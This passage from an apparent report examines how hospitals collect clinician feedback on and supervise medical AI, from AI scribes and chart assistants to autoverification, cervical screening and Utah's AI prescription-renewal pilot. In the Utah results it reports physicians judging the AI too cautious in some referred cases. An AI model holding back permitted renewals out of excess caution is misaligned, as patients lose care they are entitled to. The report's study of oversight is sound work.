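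The opposite problem is that a few people report a great deal. One UCSF physician wrote 151 comments, almost a third of the total. The researchers set aside comments unrelated to safety and sorted the remaining 390 by topic. The largest topic was medication errors, with 72 comments, followed by sleep medicine, with 67 that apparently came from a single sleep specialist. The scribe may be especially bad at sleep medicine, or it may be equally bad at cardiology without any cardiologist reporting the errors.

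Dai and colleagues tried to correct for this by keeping at most ten comments from each physician. The limit affected only five physicians but cut the comments from 390 to 101, so those five must have written about 340 of the original 390. A separate sleep topic remained even with the limit.

Voluntary comments can still reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. For example, one detailed comment is enough to establish that an AI scribe can invent a diagnosis. To estimate how often that happens, a hospital needs someone to check a random sample, as Griot and colleagues recommend.

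### Rejected answers and wrong answers

A thumbs down means the user didn't like the answer, but the answer may still be correct. In Stanford's cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Some physicians complained of false or missing information. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians need more specific detail, while a general summary may be enough for a nurse practitioner's work. The numbers are so small that one or two demanding physicians could account for most of the difference.

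Several of the Brussels ratings are even harder to interpret. One doctor marked an answer as a hallucination (something the model made up) because the notes didn't mention that the team was considering palliative care, but added that the team was in fact considering it. Another gave a thumbs up but commented that the assistant had got an eye operation wrong. Someone who counted only the thumbs would record the first answer as an error and the second as a success.

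For some systems, a high rejection rate is part of the design. Stanford has an automated screen that searches records for infections after surgery and passes possible cases to a trained reviewer. Its designers wanted it to miss as few infections as possible, so they aimed for the reviewer to confirm only 10% of the cases it flags and reject the other 90%.

Accepted answers can contain errors too. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe ChatEHR, which appears to be the same Stanford assistant. About 5% of its users gave feedback, and two-thirds of that was positive. But when the team checked 719 of its summaries against patients' records, they found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. In an earlier sample, the errors were mostly about the order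 of events, numerical values and who had done what. Many of these may have been too minor to affect care, and a summary with a wrong date can still save a doctor half an hour, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have revealed the errors.

Clinicians also have no button for rating an output that never appeared. Another ChatEHR tool flags patients who might be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians agreed with it 81% of the time. They judged only the patients it had flagged, so the figure doesn't measure how many suitable patients it missed. Stanford adds such judgments to its test cases, which it reruns when a language model changes. Unless staff also review some unflagged patients, a new model could miss more suitable patients without doing worse against the judgments that clinicians add.

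### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

Ratings may be more useful for predicting what clinicians will dislike. Unell and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on Stanford's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, of which 878 remained after they removed follow-up questions, incomplete entries and tests. Before the assistant answers a question, the model estimates the risk that the user will reject the answer. The researchers tested it on 19 weeks of later ratings, retraining it each week as new ones arrived.

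The model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.719. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of one rejected and one accepted answer, the model would give the rejected one the higher risk about 72% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

An AUROC doesn't show what would happen if a hospital used the model, because the hospital must choose the risk threshold at which to act. The researchers report the results at several thresholds. Users rejected 168 of the 427 answers in the test.

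| Threshold | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that users rejected | Rejected answers not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 25 | 22 | 146 |
| Medium | 263 | 138 | 30 |
| Low | 415 | 167 | 1 |

With the high threshold, the assistant could withhold 25 answers, only three of which users would have liked, but users would still reject 146 of the answers it gave. The low threshold flags nearly every answer users would reject, but it puts a warning on 97% of all answers.

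The model predicted dissatisfaction almost as well from the user's profession, department and choice of language model alone as it did when it was also given the question. Its predictions therefore partly reflect which clinicians tend to be dissatisfied. Because it predicts dissatisfaction rather than danger, it could also give a low risk score to a fluent summary with the wrong drug dose if users tend to accept summaries of that kind.

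### Corrections as training data

Every time a doctor edits an AI draft, the hospital gets both the AI's version and the one the doctor approved. Developers could train a model to produce the approved version instead of the original. This would be cheap and wouldn't require anyone to press a feedback button.

The doctor's version starts from the AI's, so it can retain the AI's mistakes. One AI scribe at Davis wrote that a patient should take a medicine for a month, when the doctor had said to continue it only if a condition was met. A doctor writing the note unaided would probably include the condition, but one skimming a fluent draft may leave the sentence alone. The signed note then appears to confirm that the AI was right, and if developers train on it, they teach the model to repeat its mistake. Omissions are especially likely to survive because there is no incorrect text on the page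 for the doctor to notice.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of errors too. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The scribe probably wasn't that much worse for the second physician, who may have preferred a different style or read more carefully. Taylor suggests monitoring trends in editing for signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant, which seems a better use of the figures than treating each edit as a label.

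The same problem arises with images. In a programme in Moscow, AI read each mammogram first and a radiologist read it second, and the researchers treated the radiologist's conclusion as correct when they monitored the AI. If both missed a cancer, that would count as agreement. Biopsy results and readings by people who haven't seen the AI's output are more expensive, but they don't depend on that output.

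### When a useful warning spoils the data

Predictive models have a further problem, because doctors act on the predictions and change what happens. Suppose 100 patients have a certain pattern of blood results, and 40 of them would go into septic shock without early treatment. A model trained on old records learns that the pattern carries a 40% risk, and it alerts staff whenever the risk is above 20%.

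Doctors respond to the alerts by giving all 100 patients antibiotics early. This prevents three-quarters of the expected cases of shock, leaving 10. A year later, the hospital retrains the model on its recent records.

| Period | Patients with the pattern | Patients who go into shock | Risk in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the model | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| With alerts and early treatment | 100 | 10 | 10% |
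| After retraining, without alerts | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The retrained model assigns the pattern a 10% risk, which is below the threshold, so it stops sending alerts. If doctors now rely on the alerts, 30 more patients go into shock. Retraining the model again would bring the alerts back, and the cycle could repeat. The effect would be smaller in a real hospital, where some doctors ignore the alert and others would have treated the patient anyway.

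Clinicians' feedback can make this worse. In the second period, 90 of the 100 patients with an alert did not go into shock, 30 of them because of the alert. A nurse looking back could reasonably mark all 90 alerts as false.

Developers can try to correct for this by including the treatment in the data and having the model estimate the risk without treatment. But if every patient with the pattern received antibiotics, the model has no recent untreated patients to learn from. The hospital could keep using the old records, which become less relevant as patients and practice change. It could also withhold the alert from a small random group, but many doctors would find that hard to justify once they believe the alert saves lives.

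Stanford could run into a similar problem if it used its rejection model to withhold answers. Nobody can rate an answer the assistant didn't give, so the model would stop getting evidence about the questions it blocks, including those blocked by mistake.

### Changing a prompt or retraining a model

Feedback on a language model often leads to a new prompt. This changes the model's instructions but not the model itself, so engineers can do it in a day and undo it if it goes wrong. Retraining changes the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs, so any output could change, including ones nobody complained about.

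Clinicians' comments on Hyperscribe became more favorable as it received prompt changes and other small fixes. Reports of errors fell from 78.6% of comments in September 2025 to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. We can't tell whether errors became rarer, because the paper doesn't report how many consultations the comments came from. Clinicians with complaints may also have stopped using the tool, although the researchers think that continued comments suggest otherwise. The lead author works for Canvas.

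The median test score, however, stayed between 83% and 84% across the first four versions, which changed prompts and the way the software structures its output. It rose to about 95% in the fifth version, when the team moved to newer language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shah, Hines and colleagues conclude that better models improved quality more than the other changes did. The fixes may still have been worthwhile, because a rare but serious mistake, such as listing a patient's father's illness as her own, hardly affects a median, and the test cases don't cover faults like a recording that users couldn't stop while it was paused.

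The Moscow programme is an example of retraining. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) followed Celsus's commercial mammogram-reading AI through almost three years of testing and updates. Thirty-three radiologists clicked "agree" or "disagree" 8,406 times and disagreed in 20.8% of cases. An expert also reviewed a random sample every month, and the developer received the results. The AI's AUROC on a fixed set of 100 examinations rose from 0.73 to 0.91.

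It is unclear how much of this was due to the radiologists. The first improvement, from 0.73 to 0.81, came before the software entered clinical use, so their clicks can't have caused it. The developer also added training data and redesigned parts of the model several times. Radiologists' requests led to new features, including the BI-RADS categories they use in their own reports. But the paper doesn't compare the updates with what the developer would have done without the feedback. The test set was also small, at 100 examinations, and testing every version on it makes it easier to tune the software to those cases.

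The share of examinations with technical defects, such as images that the software failed to analyse, fell from 9.0% to 1.0%. Some of these defects came from wrong settings on the mammography machines, which technologists can correct without any change to the AI.

#### Approving changes in advance

A developer that retrains a regulated medical device can't always release the new version straight away. In the United States, a company generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement protects patients from untested updates, but a device with a known fault can remain in use while the company prepares an application.

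A predetermined change control plan is meant to shorten that delay. The company describes future changes when it first applies and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them later without applying again. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise such plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, the company must list the intended changes, describe how it will collect data, retrain the system, and test and release each change, and assess the benefits and risks. The device must keep its original intended use.

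Suppose an AI system that reads chest X-rays keeps marking nipple shadows as lung nodules. A plan might let the company retrain it on films from more hospitals, then release the new version and tell users what has changed if it makes fewer false marks and finds at least as many real nodules on a separate test set. If the new version misses more nodules, the company can't release it under the plan, even if many radiologists have complained about the shadows.

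Radiologists' reports would help the company find the problem, but they wouldn't be enough to retrain the AI. The plan has to explain where the correct answers in the training and test data come from, and a click on "disagree" would be hard to defend as a correct answer when the person clicking has seen the AI's mark. A plan would probably not have covered all of Celsus's changes in Moscow, since the developer added new types of finding and replaced much of the model's design.

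If a language model is part of a regulated device, the company has to consider whether a new prompt affects the device's safety, as it would for any other change. In the United States, it is unclear whether AI scribes count as medical devices. The Brussels hospital built its own assistant and notified the Belgian regulator of it as an in-house medical device, so the hospital can make changes itself but has to meet the safety and quality requirements for such devices. It first tests a new model on exam questions and its own standard tasks. Selected physicians then try the model on real cases for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their feedback.

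### What radiologists want from a feedback tool

Radiologists want to mark an AI finding as right or wrong, show where the error is and, if they choose, add a short comment, without leaving the screen where they read the image. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays every day for four years, as well as 10 AI experts. The radiologists considered feedback essential. They were particularly annoyed when the AI kept repeating obvious errors, such as marking nipple shadows or heart monitor leads as disease.

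To improve a model, the AI experts wanted to know what kind of error it made, where, and what might have caused it, not just whether it was right or wrong. But they warned that clinicians won't use a tool that slows them down, and one said even a single extra click is too many if a doctor has to repeat it 100 times.

These aims conflict, and the interviews can't show how radiologists would behave if they had such a tool. Clinicians in Brussels had a similar tool, with a rating, a list of reasons and space for a comment, and they rated fewer than 1% of answers.

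A hospital could resolve some of the conflict by asking for different feedback at different times. Radiologists would always be able to flag errors they happen to notice with one click. Each radiologist would also review a few randomly chosen cases in detail every month, during time the hospital sets aside. At the speed of the Davis physicians, filling in the form for ten cases would take a little over six minutes, plus the time needed to check the cases. The random cases would show how common errors are, including on images that nobody would have flagged.

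## What can technicians and technologists check?

Technologists and technicians acquire, prepare or process clinical data, so they can check whether an AI system received a good-quality image or sample from the right patient. Physicians usually can't check this because they see only the result. Some technologists also check the AI's output, and in cervical screening they are often the only people who do.

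A radiographer may know that a patient couldn't stand and had the X-ray lying down, which makes the heart look larger than it is. They may also know that someone changed the scanner's settings that morning, or that the patient is a child and the makers tested the software only on adults. In a laboratory, the person handling the tube can see problems with the sample. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* lists common faults, including clots, burst red cells, too little blood, the wrong kind of tube and the wrong patient's name.

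Some AI systems accept only a narrow range of inputs. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the instructions for a system that helps staff read cervical smears, allows only slides prepared on three of the company's processing machines and coloured with one stain. The slides must also be clean, with a dry coverslip in the right place. A pathologist viewing the images on a screen may not know which machine prepared the slide.

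### How a swapped label produces a wrong prediction

Suppose a nurse takes blood from two patients and swaps the labels. The laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. One patient has failing kidneys and a creatinine level of 300 micromoles per litre. The other patient's level is 80, which is normal. The laboratory measures both samples correctly, but the record shows 80 for the patient with failing kidneys.

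An AI risk score for kidney injury uses the creatinine result of 80 and gives this patient a 2% risk. The input looks normal because it is a real result from a different, healthy person. A doctor who checks the score against the record finds the same normal creatinine, which seems to confirm the score. An explanation of the score wouldn't help, since it would include the same wrong number.

A laboratory technologist could catch the error with a delta check, which compares the result with the patient's earlier ones. If the creatinine was 280 yesterday, a fall to 80 is very unlikely without dialysis. The average size of the patient's red blood cells is also useful to compare, because it rarely changes much overnight. But a new patient has no earlier results, so the technologist could easily miss the error.

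### Radiographers and image quality

Radiographers already judge each image as they take it, and radiologists usually comment only on the poor ones. Abdullah's editorial *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Image Quality* (2025) argues that AI could grade the image at the machine, while the patient is still there for a repeat. It discusses a study by Liu and colleagues in which two AI models separated poor chest X-rays from adequate ones with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.95.

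As Abdullah points out, researchers also need to report sensitivity and specificity at the thresholds a clinic would use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films are poor, and the AI flags 90 of them but also flags 10% of the good ones, which is another 90 films. A radiographer who repeated every flagged film would expose 90 patients to more radiation for no benefit. The radiographer therefore has to check the AI's grade, and may know, for example, that a breathless patient can't do better on a second attempt. Abdullah suggests tracking the repeat rate and the radiation dose per examination, which would show whether radiographers were repeating too many films.

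Abdullah also wants radiographers to co-lead routine monitoring of these tools for drift, and for bias across age groups, body types and equipment makers. This makes sense because radiographers are likely to know when a machine or procedure has changed, and they can often fix the kind of image problem that the NHS drift-monitoring test detected. Radiologists may also need the help. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, based on interviews with 16 radiologists, found that few had robust monitoring and that they were short of resources for it. But Abdullah's proposal is an opinion, and neither source compares monitoring with and without radiographers.

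### Correcting AI-drawn organ outlines

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan so that planning software can limit the dose to healthy tissue. AI can draft the organ outlines for staff to correct. Depending on the hospital, the person who corrects them may be a doctor, a therapeutic radiographer or a dosimetrist, who plans how to deliver the dose.

A common way to compare the draft with the corrected outline is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes:

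Dice = 2 × overlap / (draft + corrected).

The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. But an outline can score high and still contain a dangerous error. Suppose the spinal cord crosses 40 slices of a scan, with about the same area on each. The AI outlines it perfectly on 38 slices and misses the last two. The score is 2 × 38 / (38 + 40), or about 0.97. If the slices are 3 mm apart, the planning software treats 6 mm of spinal cord as ordinary tissue and may allow too much radiation there.

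Now suppose the AI covers all 40 slices but draws the cord 10% too wide. The score falls to about 0.90, although this outline protects the cord better. If the tumour is close by, however, the software might give it too little radiation. Staff therefore have to check where the outlines differ as well as by how much.

Hospitals can also measure how long staff spend editing, although light editing is as hard to interpret here as it is for AI-drafted notes. Having staff outline a few scans from scratch would help show how many of the AI's mistakes remain in the approved outlines.

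The edits can help the developer only if the hospital saves both the original and edited versions and has an agreement to send them. Even then, the developer would need to know which edits corrected errors and which followed local preferences, such as where to draw the boundary between two organs.

### Laboratories that release most results automatically

Medical laboratories have already moved many of their staff from checking every result to supervising software that does. In autoverification, the software applies rules to each test result and either releases it to the patient's record or holds it for a person to review. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* explains that the laboratory's medical staff establish, document and test the rules. These systems generally use written rules rather than machine learning.

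Without autoverification, someone has to weigh each result against the patient's age, diagnosis and earlier results, and any warnings from the analyser. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes this as subjective and heavily dependent on experience. Staff also tire when they have to judge many reports quickly.

One useful rule relies on the reference change value (RCV), the smallest change between two results that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain. A common formula is

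RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(*A*² + *B*²),

where *A* is the percentage variation in the measurement and *B* is the normal variation within one person. If *A* is 3% and *B* is 6%, the RCV is about 19%. The software would hold a result that was 30% above the patient's last one, even if both were in the normal range.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a laboratory that used an autoverification system to release results automatically for 75.2% of the 57,488 thyroid specimens it processed in three months of 2022. The rate is much lower at the laboratory described in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, which has 25,487 rules covering many kinds of test. Its software makes recommendations on 250,000 reports a day, or 87% of the total, but issues only about 80,000 automatically, roughly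 28% of all reports.

#### Testing the rules

Laboratories test the rules in stages before relying on them. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes this process for blood-clotting tests. Staff first ran the rules on old records, including abnormal cases chosen to see whether the software would stop them. They then ran the software on live cases on separate computers, without sending its reports to the hospital. During this stage, staff continued to check and release every result so that they could compare their decisions with the software's.

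The thyroid laboratory also had two senior technologists review a random sample of 151 results that the software had passed during a trial. They found none that it should have held, but zero errors in 151 results is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, around 850 of the 43,224 specimens released over the next three months would have needed review. The real number may be far lower, but the laboratory would need a larger sample to know.

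Most results the software held were worth a technologist's time. In a sample of 381 held specimens, 345 needed retesting or further review, and the software had stopped the other 36 only because a thyroid value was outside its set limits. A much smaller share of drug-safety alerts are relevant to a patient's treatment, although that is a harder standard to meet than needing "further review".

Rules that look at one patient at a time can miss a fault that affects every patient's results. If an analyser starts reading 8% too high, most results will stay within their limits and the software will release them. Technologists check for this by regularly running control samples with known values. These samples are like the seeded errors a radiology department could use, except that they test the machine rather than the reviewer.

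Much of this would work for AI that acts without someone approving each case, especially the parallel run and the random checks on released results. But staff can test a written rule directly. If the rule holds any potassium result above 6, they can enter 5.9 and 6.1 and check that only 6.1 is held. A machine-learning model may have no clear boundary to test, so a hospital would have to rely more on sampling.

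### Cervical screening and the daily slide limit

A cytotechnologist examines cells from a cervical smear and passes suspicious slides to a pathologist. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing wrong, the slide may not get a second review. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72.7% of cases at a large laboratory in Dallas had only one reviewer. An error at this stage may therefore go unnoticed until the patient's next test.

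Machines have helped with this work for more than 20 years. The ThinPrep Imaging System, approved in the United States in 2003, selects 22 fields on each slide for the cytotechnologist to view. If any of them look abnormal, the cytotechnologist examines the whole slide. Hologic's newer AI system shows a gallery of cells instead, and the cytotechnologist has to look at all of them because they are not shown in ranked order.

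US rules let one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. The laboratory's technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist and reassess it every six months. Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, explains that the first approvals for two machines allowed up to 200 and 170 slides a day. Inspectors later found that laboratories were counting slides incorrectly and that both machines did not reliably identify unsatisfactory slides. In 2010, regulators introduced the current counting method, which also applies to Hologic's AI system.

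| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts as | Most allowed in a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the images the machine selected | 0.5 slides | 200 |
| The whole slide, without the machine | 1 slide | 100 |
| The selected images and then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 66 |

#### What happens when cytotechnologists speed up

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) provides the best direct evidence that speed lowers detection. Three cytotechnologists using the ThinPrep Imaging System worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks, and then tried to go about 15% faster for two weeks. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

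Their average rose from about 88 to 118 slides a day, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. They examined the whole slide in 20.1% of cases, down from 25.2%. The share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. The share of abnormal slides they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, though this rise could be due to chance.

The size of the drop in abnormal findings is uncertain because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The counts for the three individuals give 8.6% in the last phase, but the combined count gives 9.7%, which is close enough to the original rate that the difference could be chance. Still, the interviews support the idea that accuracy suffered. The cytotechnologists said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. They were working so fast that they sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast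 on the current slide or two slides earlier.

The official method counts 118 slides, a fifth of them examined in full, as only about 83, well below the limit of 100. So the rules allow a pace at which these three people apparently missed more. Because "cytotechnologists are not machines," as Elsheikh put it in CAP Today, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's average not exceed 70 by this method and that staff examine at least 15% of slides in full.

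By contrast, the proposed revisions in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) would apparently raise the state's limit to 100 cervical slides a day for everyone. The current limit is 80, or 96 for experienced staff with the director's approval.

#### Does AI make a faster pace safe?

The FDA allows up to 200 cases a day with Hologic's AI system, partly because of a study in which 12 cytologists each read about 490 cases. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* reports that the faster cytologists were no less accurate. But this compares different people, and a skilled cytologist may be both fast and accurate yet still miss more when a manager asks for twice as many slides.

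The AI did help teams in that study catch more high-grade abnormalities and cancers (81.5%, compared with 74.0% under the microscope), though they also raised more false alarms. It also helped them recognise inadequate slides, such as those with too few cells to judge, which can look normal because there is little on them to see. Teams called inadequate slides normal in 39 of 102 readings under the microscope and in 20 of 102 with the AI.

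Many of the remaining errors probably happened when people looked at the images. In a separate test of 30 abnormal slides, the gallery contained at least one abnormal cell for every slide. Yet in the main study, teams with the AI called 8.3% of abnormal slides normal. Elsheikh similarly found that in most cases missed with the older machines, abnormal cells were visible in at least one of the selected fields. Better cell selection can't prevent that kind of error, but more time to look at the images might.

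The Dallas laboratory's experience is encouraging. After it introduced the AI, cytologists' average daily caseload rose from 74.5 to 94.7, while the share of cases reported as abnormal rose from 4.9% to 6.4%. Weatherhead and colleagues didn't check the abnormal results against biopsies, so some may be false alarms. One of the researchers also works for Hologic. The average caseload was less than half the 200 cases a day that the FDA allows, so the study can't show that this limit is safe.

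### Who can stop or report a faulty system?

Technologists usually have the authority to reject a bad input or question a single output, but much less say over whether the hospital keeps using the system. A radiographer can repeat a film, a laboratory technologist can hold a result, and a cytotechnologist who is unsure of the AI's images should go back to the glass slide. In New York, the laboratory director sets each person's slide limit. According to guidance, those who read the slides should have a chance to discuss cases where they disagree with a pathologist's reading, but this does not give them the power to suspend a machine.

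Laboratories can build automatic stops into their systems. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* require staff to check every autoverification rule before use, without releasing patients' results during the check. They also require automatic release to stop whenever a result fails any of the criteria.

Duties to report mostly concern patients rather than software. Anudjo, Docherty and Akudjedu (2026), in *Preliminary Clinical Evaluation in Cross‐Sectional Imaging*, explain that UK radiographers must escalate urgent or unexpected findings on any kind of scan. A radiographer who sees a brain haemorrhage that the AI missed must therefore report the haemorrhage, but this duty doesn't by itself ensure that anyone learns of the AI's error. Hologic says users of its cervical system should consider sending the FDA a voluntary report if a malfunction caused or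 could cause harm.

The EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can override or interrupt them, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes in its guidance for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. A hospital still has to decide who has the authority to do this, and whether that includes sonographers. The same review finds that professional governance is developing more slowly than regulation.

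Anudjo and colleagues also asked 12 radiographers, all postgraduate students at a UK university, how AI might affect their role in evaluating scans. The radiographers were cautiously optimistic and saw a use for AI in checking their work. These interviews help show what radiographers expect, but they can't show whether giving radiographers more authority would make AI safer.

US laboratory rules may change. In July 2026, federal agencies issued a request for information on how the rules should treat AI, including how laboratories check image quality, computers and monitors as well as the algorithm's output. The agencies have not yet proposed new rules, according to *Tying Together* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Discoveries in Health Policy.

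## How can clinicians supervise AI that acts without approval of each case?

Clinicians can let an AI system act first and check its work afterwards. To be fairly sure of seeing an error that affects one case in a hundred, they have to read several hundred randomly chosen cases, and they have to search deliberately for rarer errors. The evidence that this kind of supervision works is thin, consisting mainly of a simulation with actors, a small state pilot and a company's account of its own product.

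### The AI interviews the patient and a doctor decides later

Google's g-AMIE, a version of AMIE, interviews patients by text without a doctor supervising, but a doctor must approve any diagnosis or medical advice before the patient receives it. During the interview, a second AI agent checks each reply and rewrites any that contain individual advice. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both beside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

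This lets the doctor choose when to review. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan, answers patients directly, but a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Doctors catch bad advice sooner this way, but one must be available whenever a patient wants to chat.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases played by actors. Each actor went through the same case three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to hold back their advice and write a draft. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the drafts without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

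| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a physician. The consultation times come from an earlier AMIE study, so this comparison is looser than the others. Reviewing g-AMIE's drafts took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' drafts, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

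The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When human physicians had written the draft, edits improved the diagnoses in 12 cases. This difference fits the accuracy formula, since g-AMIE's drafts were better. Vedadi and colleagues point out that it may also be partly regression to the mean. The raters may also have disagreed with the reviewers about what a good answer looks like.

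Review helped in other ways. The physicians consistently corrected details g-AMIE had made up or misreported, and their edits improved its follow-up plans. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can find that kind of mistake by comparing the note with the transcript. Reviewers might therefore do more good by checking facts and urgency than by rewriting diagnoses, although the study didn't test this.

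The comparison with human clinicians is less impressive than it looks in the table. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses with their patients, and those in the study had no training in withholding them. Nobody in the study practised in the usual way, so it doesn't show that g-AMIE is better than an ordinary appointment. The reviewers also had no training in their task, and some wanted more ways to contact the patient. But g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and a current one might write better drafts.

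### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's arrangement goes further, because physicians are eventually supposed to see only a fraction of the AI's decisions. The AI, built by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. State and federal law technically don't allow AI to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

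The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a US prescription network. The AI then asks whether the medicine is working and whether the patient has had side effects, takes other medicines, or has allergies or new illnesses. It also asks about any laboratory tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

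The AI can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The original list of medicines it could renew had 192 entries, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. A case goes to a physician if it is complex, if it contains conflicting information, or if the patient or pharmacist requests it. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
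| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The company must report how often physicians agree with the AI, along with complaints and any harm it learns of, and the state can end the agreement at any time. But the agreement's list of benchmarks doesn't include a minimum rate of physician agreement that the AI has to reach before physicians step back.

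#### The medical board asks for a halt

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

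The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Axios in *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) that the company was following the process "as designed".

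These replies address the immediate danger, but the board's argument applies mainly to the third stage, when no physician will look at most renewals. Doctronic answers that better in its proposal, where it says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If so, the AI should be compared with the quick renewals doctors actually do, and it may well ask more questions than they would. The results so far don't include that comparison.

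Another dispute concerns how much patient information the AI should have. A doctor at the patient's usual clinic can open the record and see last month's potassium result, while the AI may have only the patient's word that the test took place. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to the patient's health record a condition of the pilot. In later slides for the board, titled *Healthcare AI*, the state listed better record and continuity-of-care requirements among its changes. It also removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation.

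The board and the state now have a joint working group that helps vet new proposals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Other doctors remain worried, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

#### What the first five months showed

The state published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. For every 100 requests, the breakdown is roughly as follows.

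| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6 wanted more information |
| Pass to a physician (28) | 19 | 9 thought the AI was too cautious |

When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, compared with 91% for the first physician alone. The second review could only raise the rate, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. A second physician would probably have wanted more information about some of those too.

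The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might approve the renewal without knowing anything was missing. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and like other clinicians they may have followed the AI's recommendation too readily.

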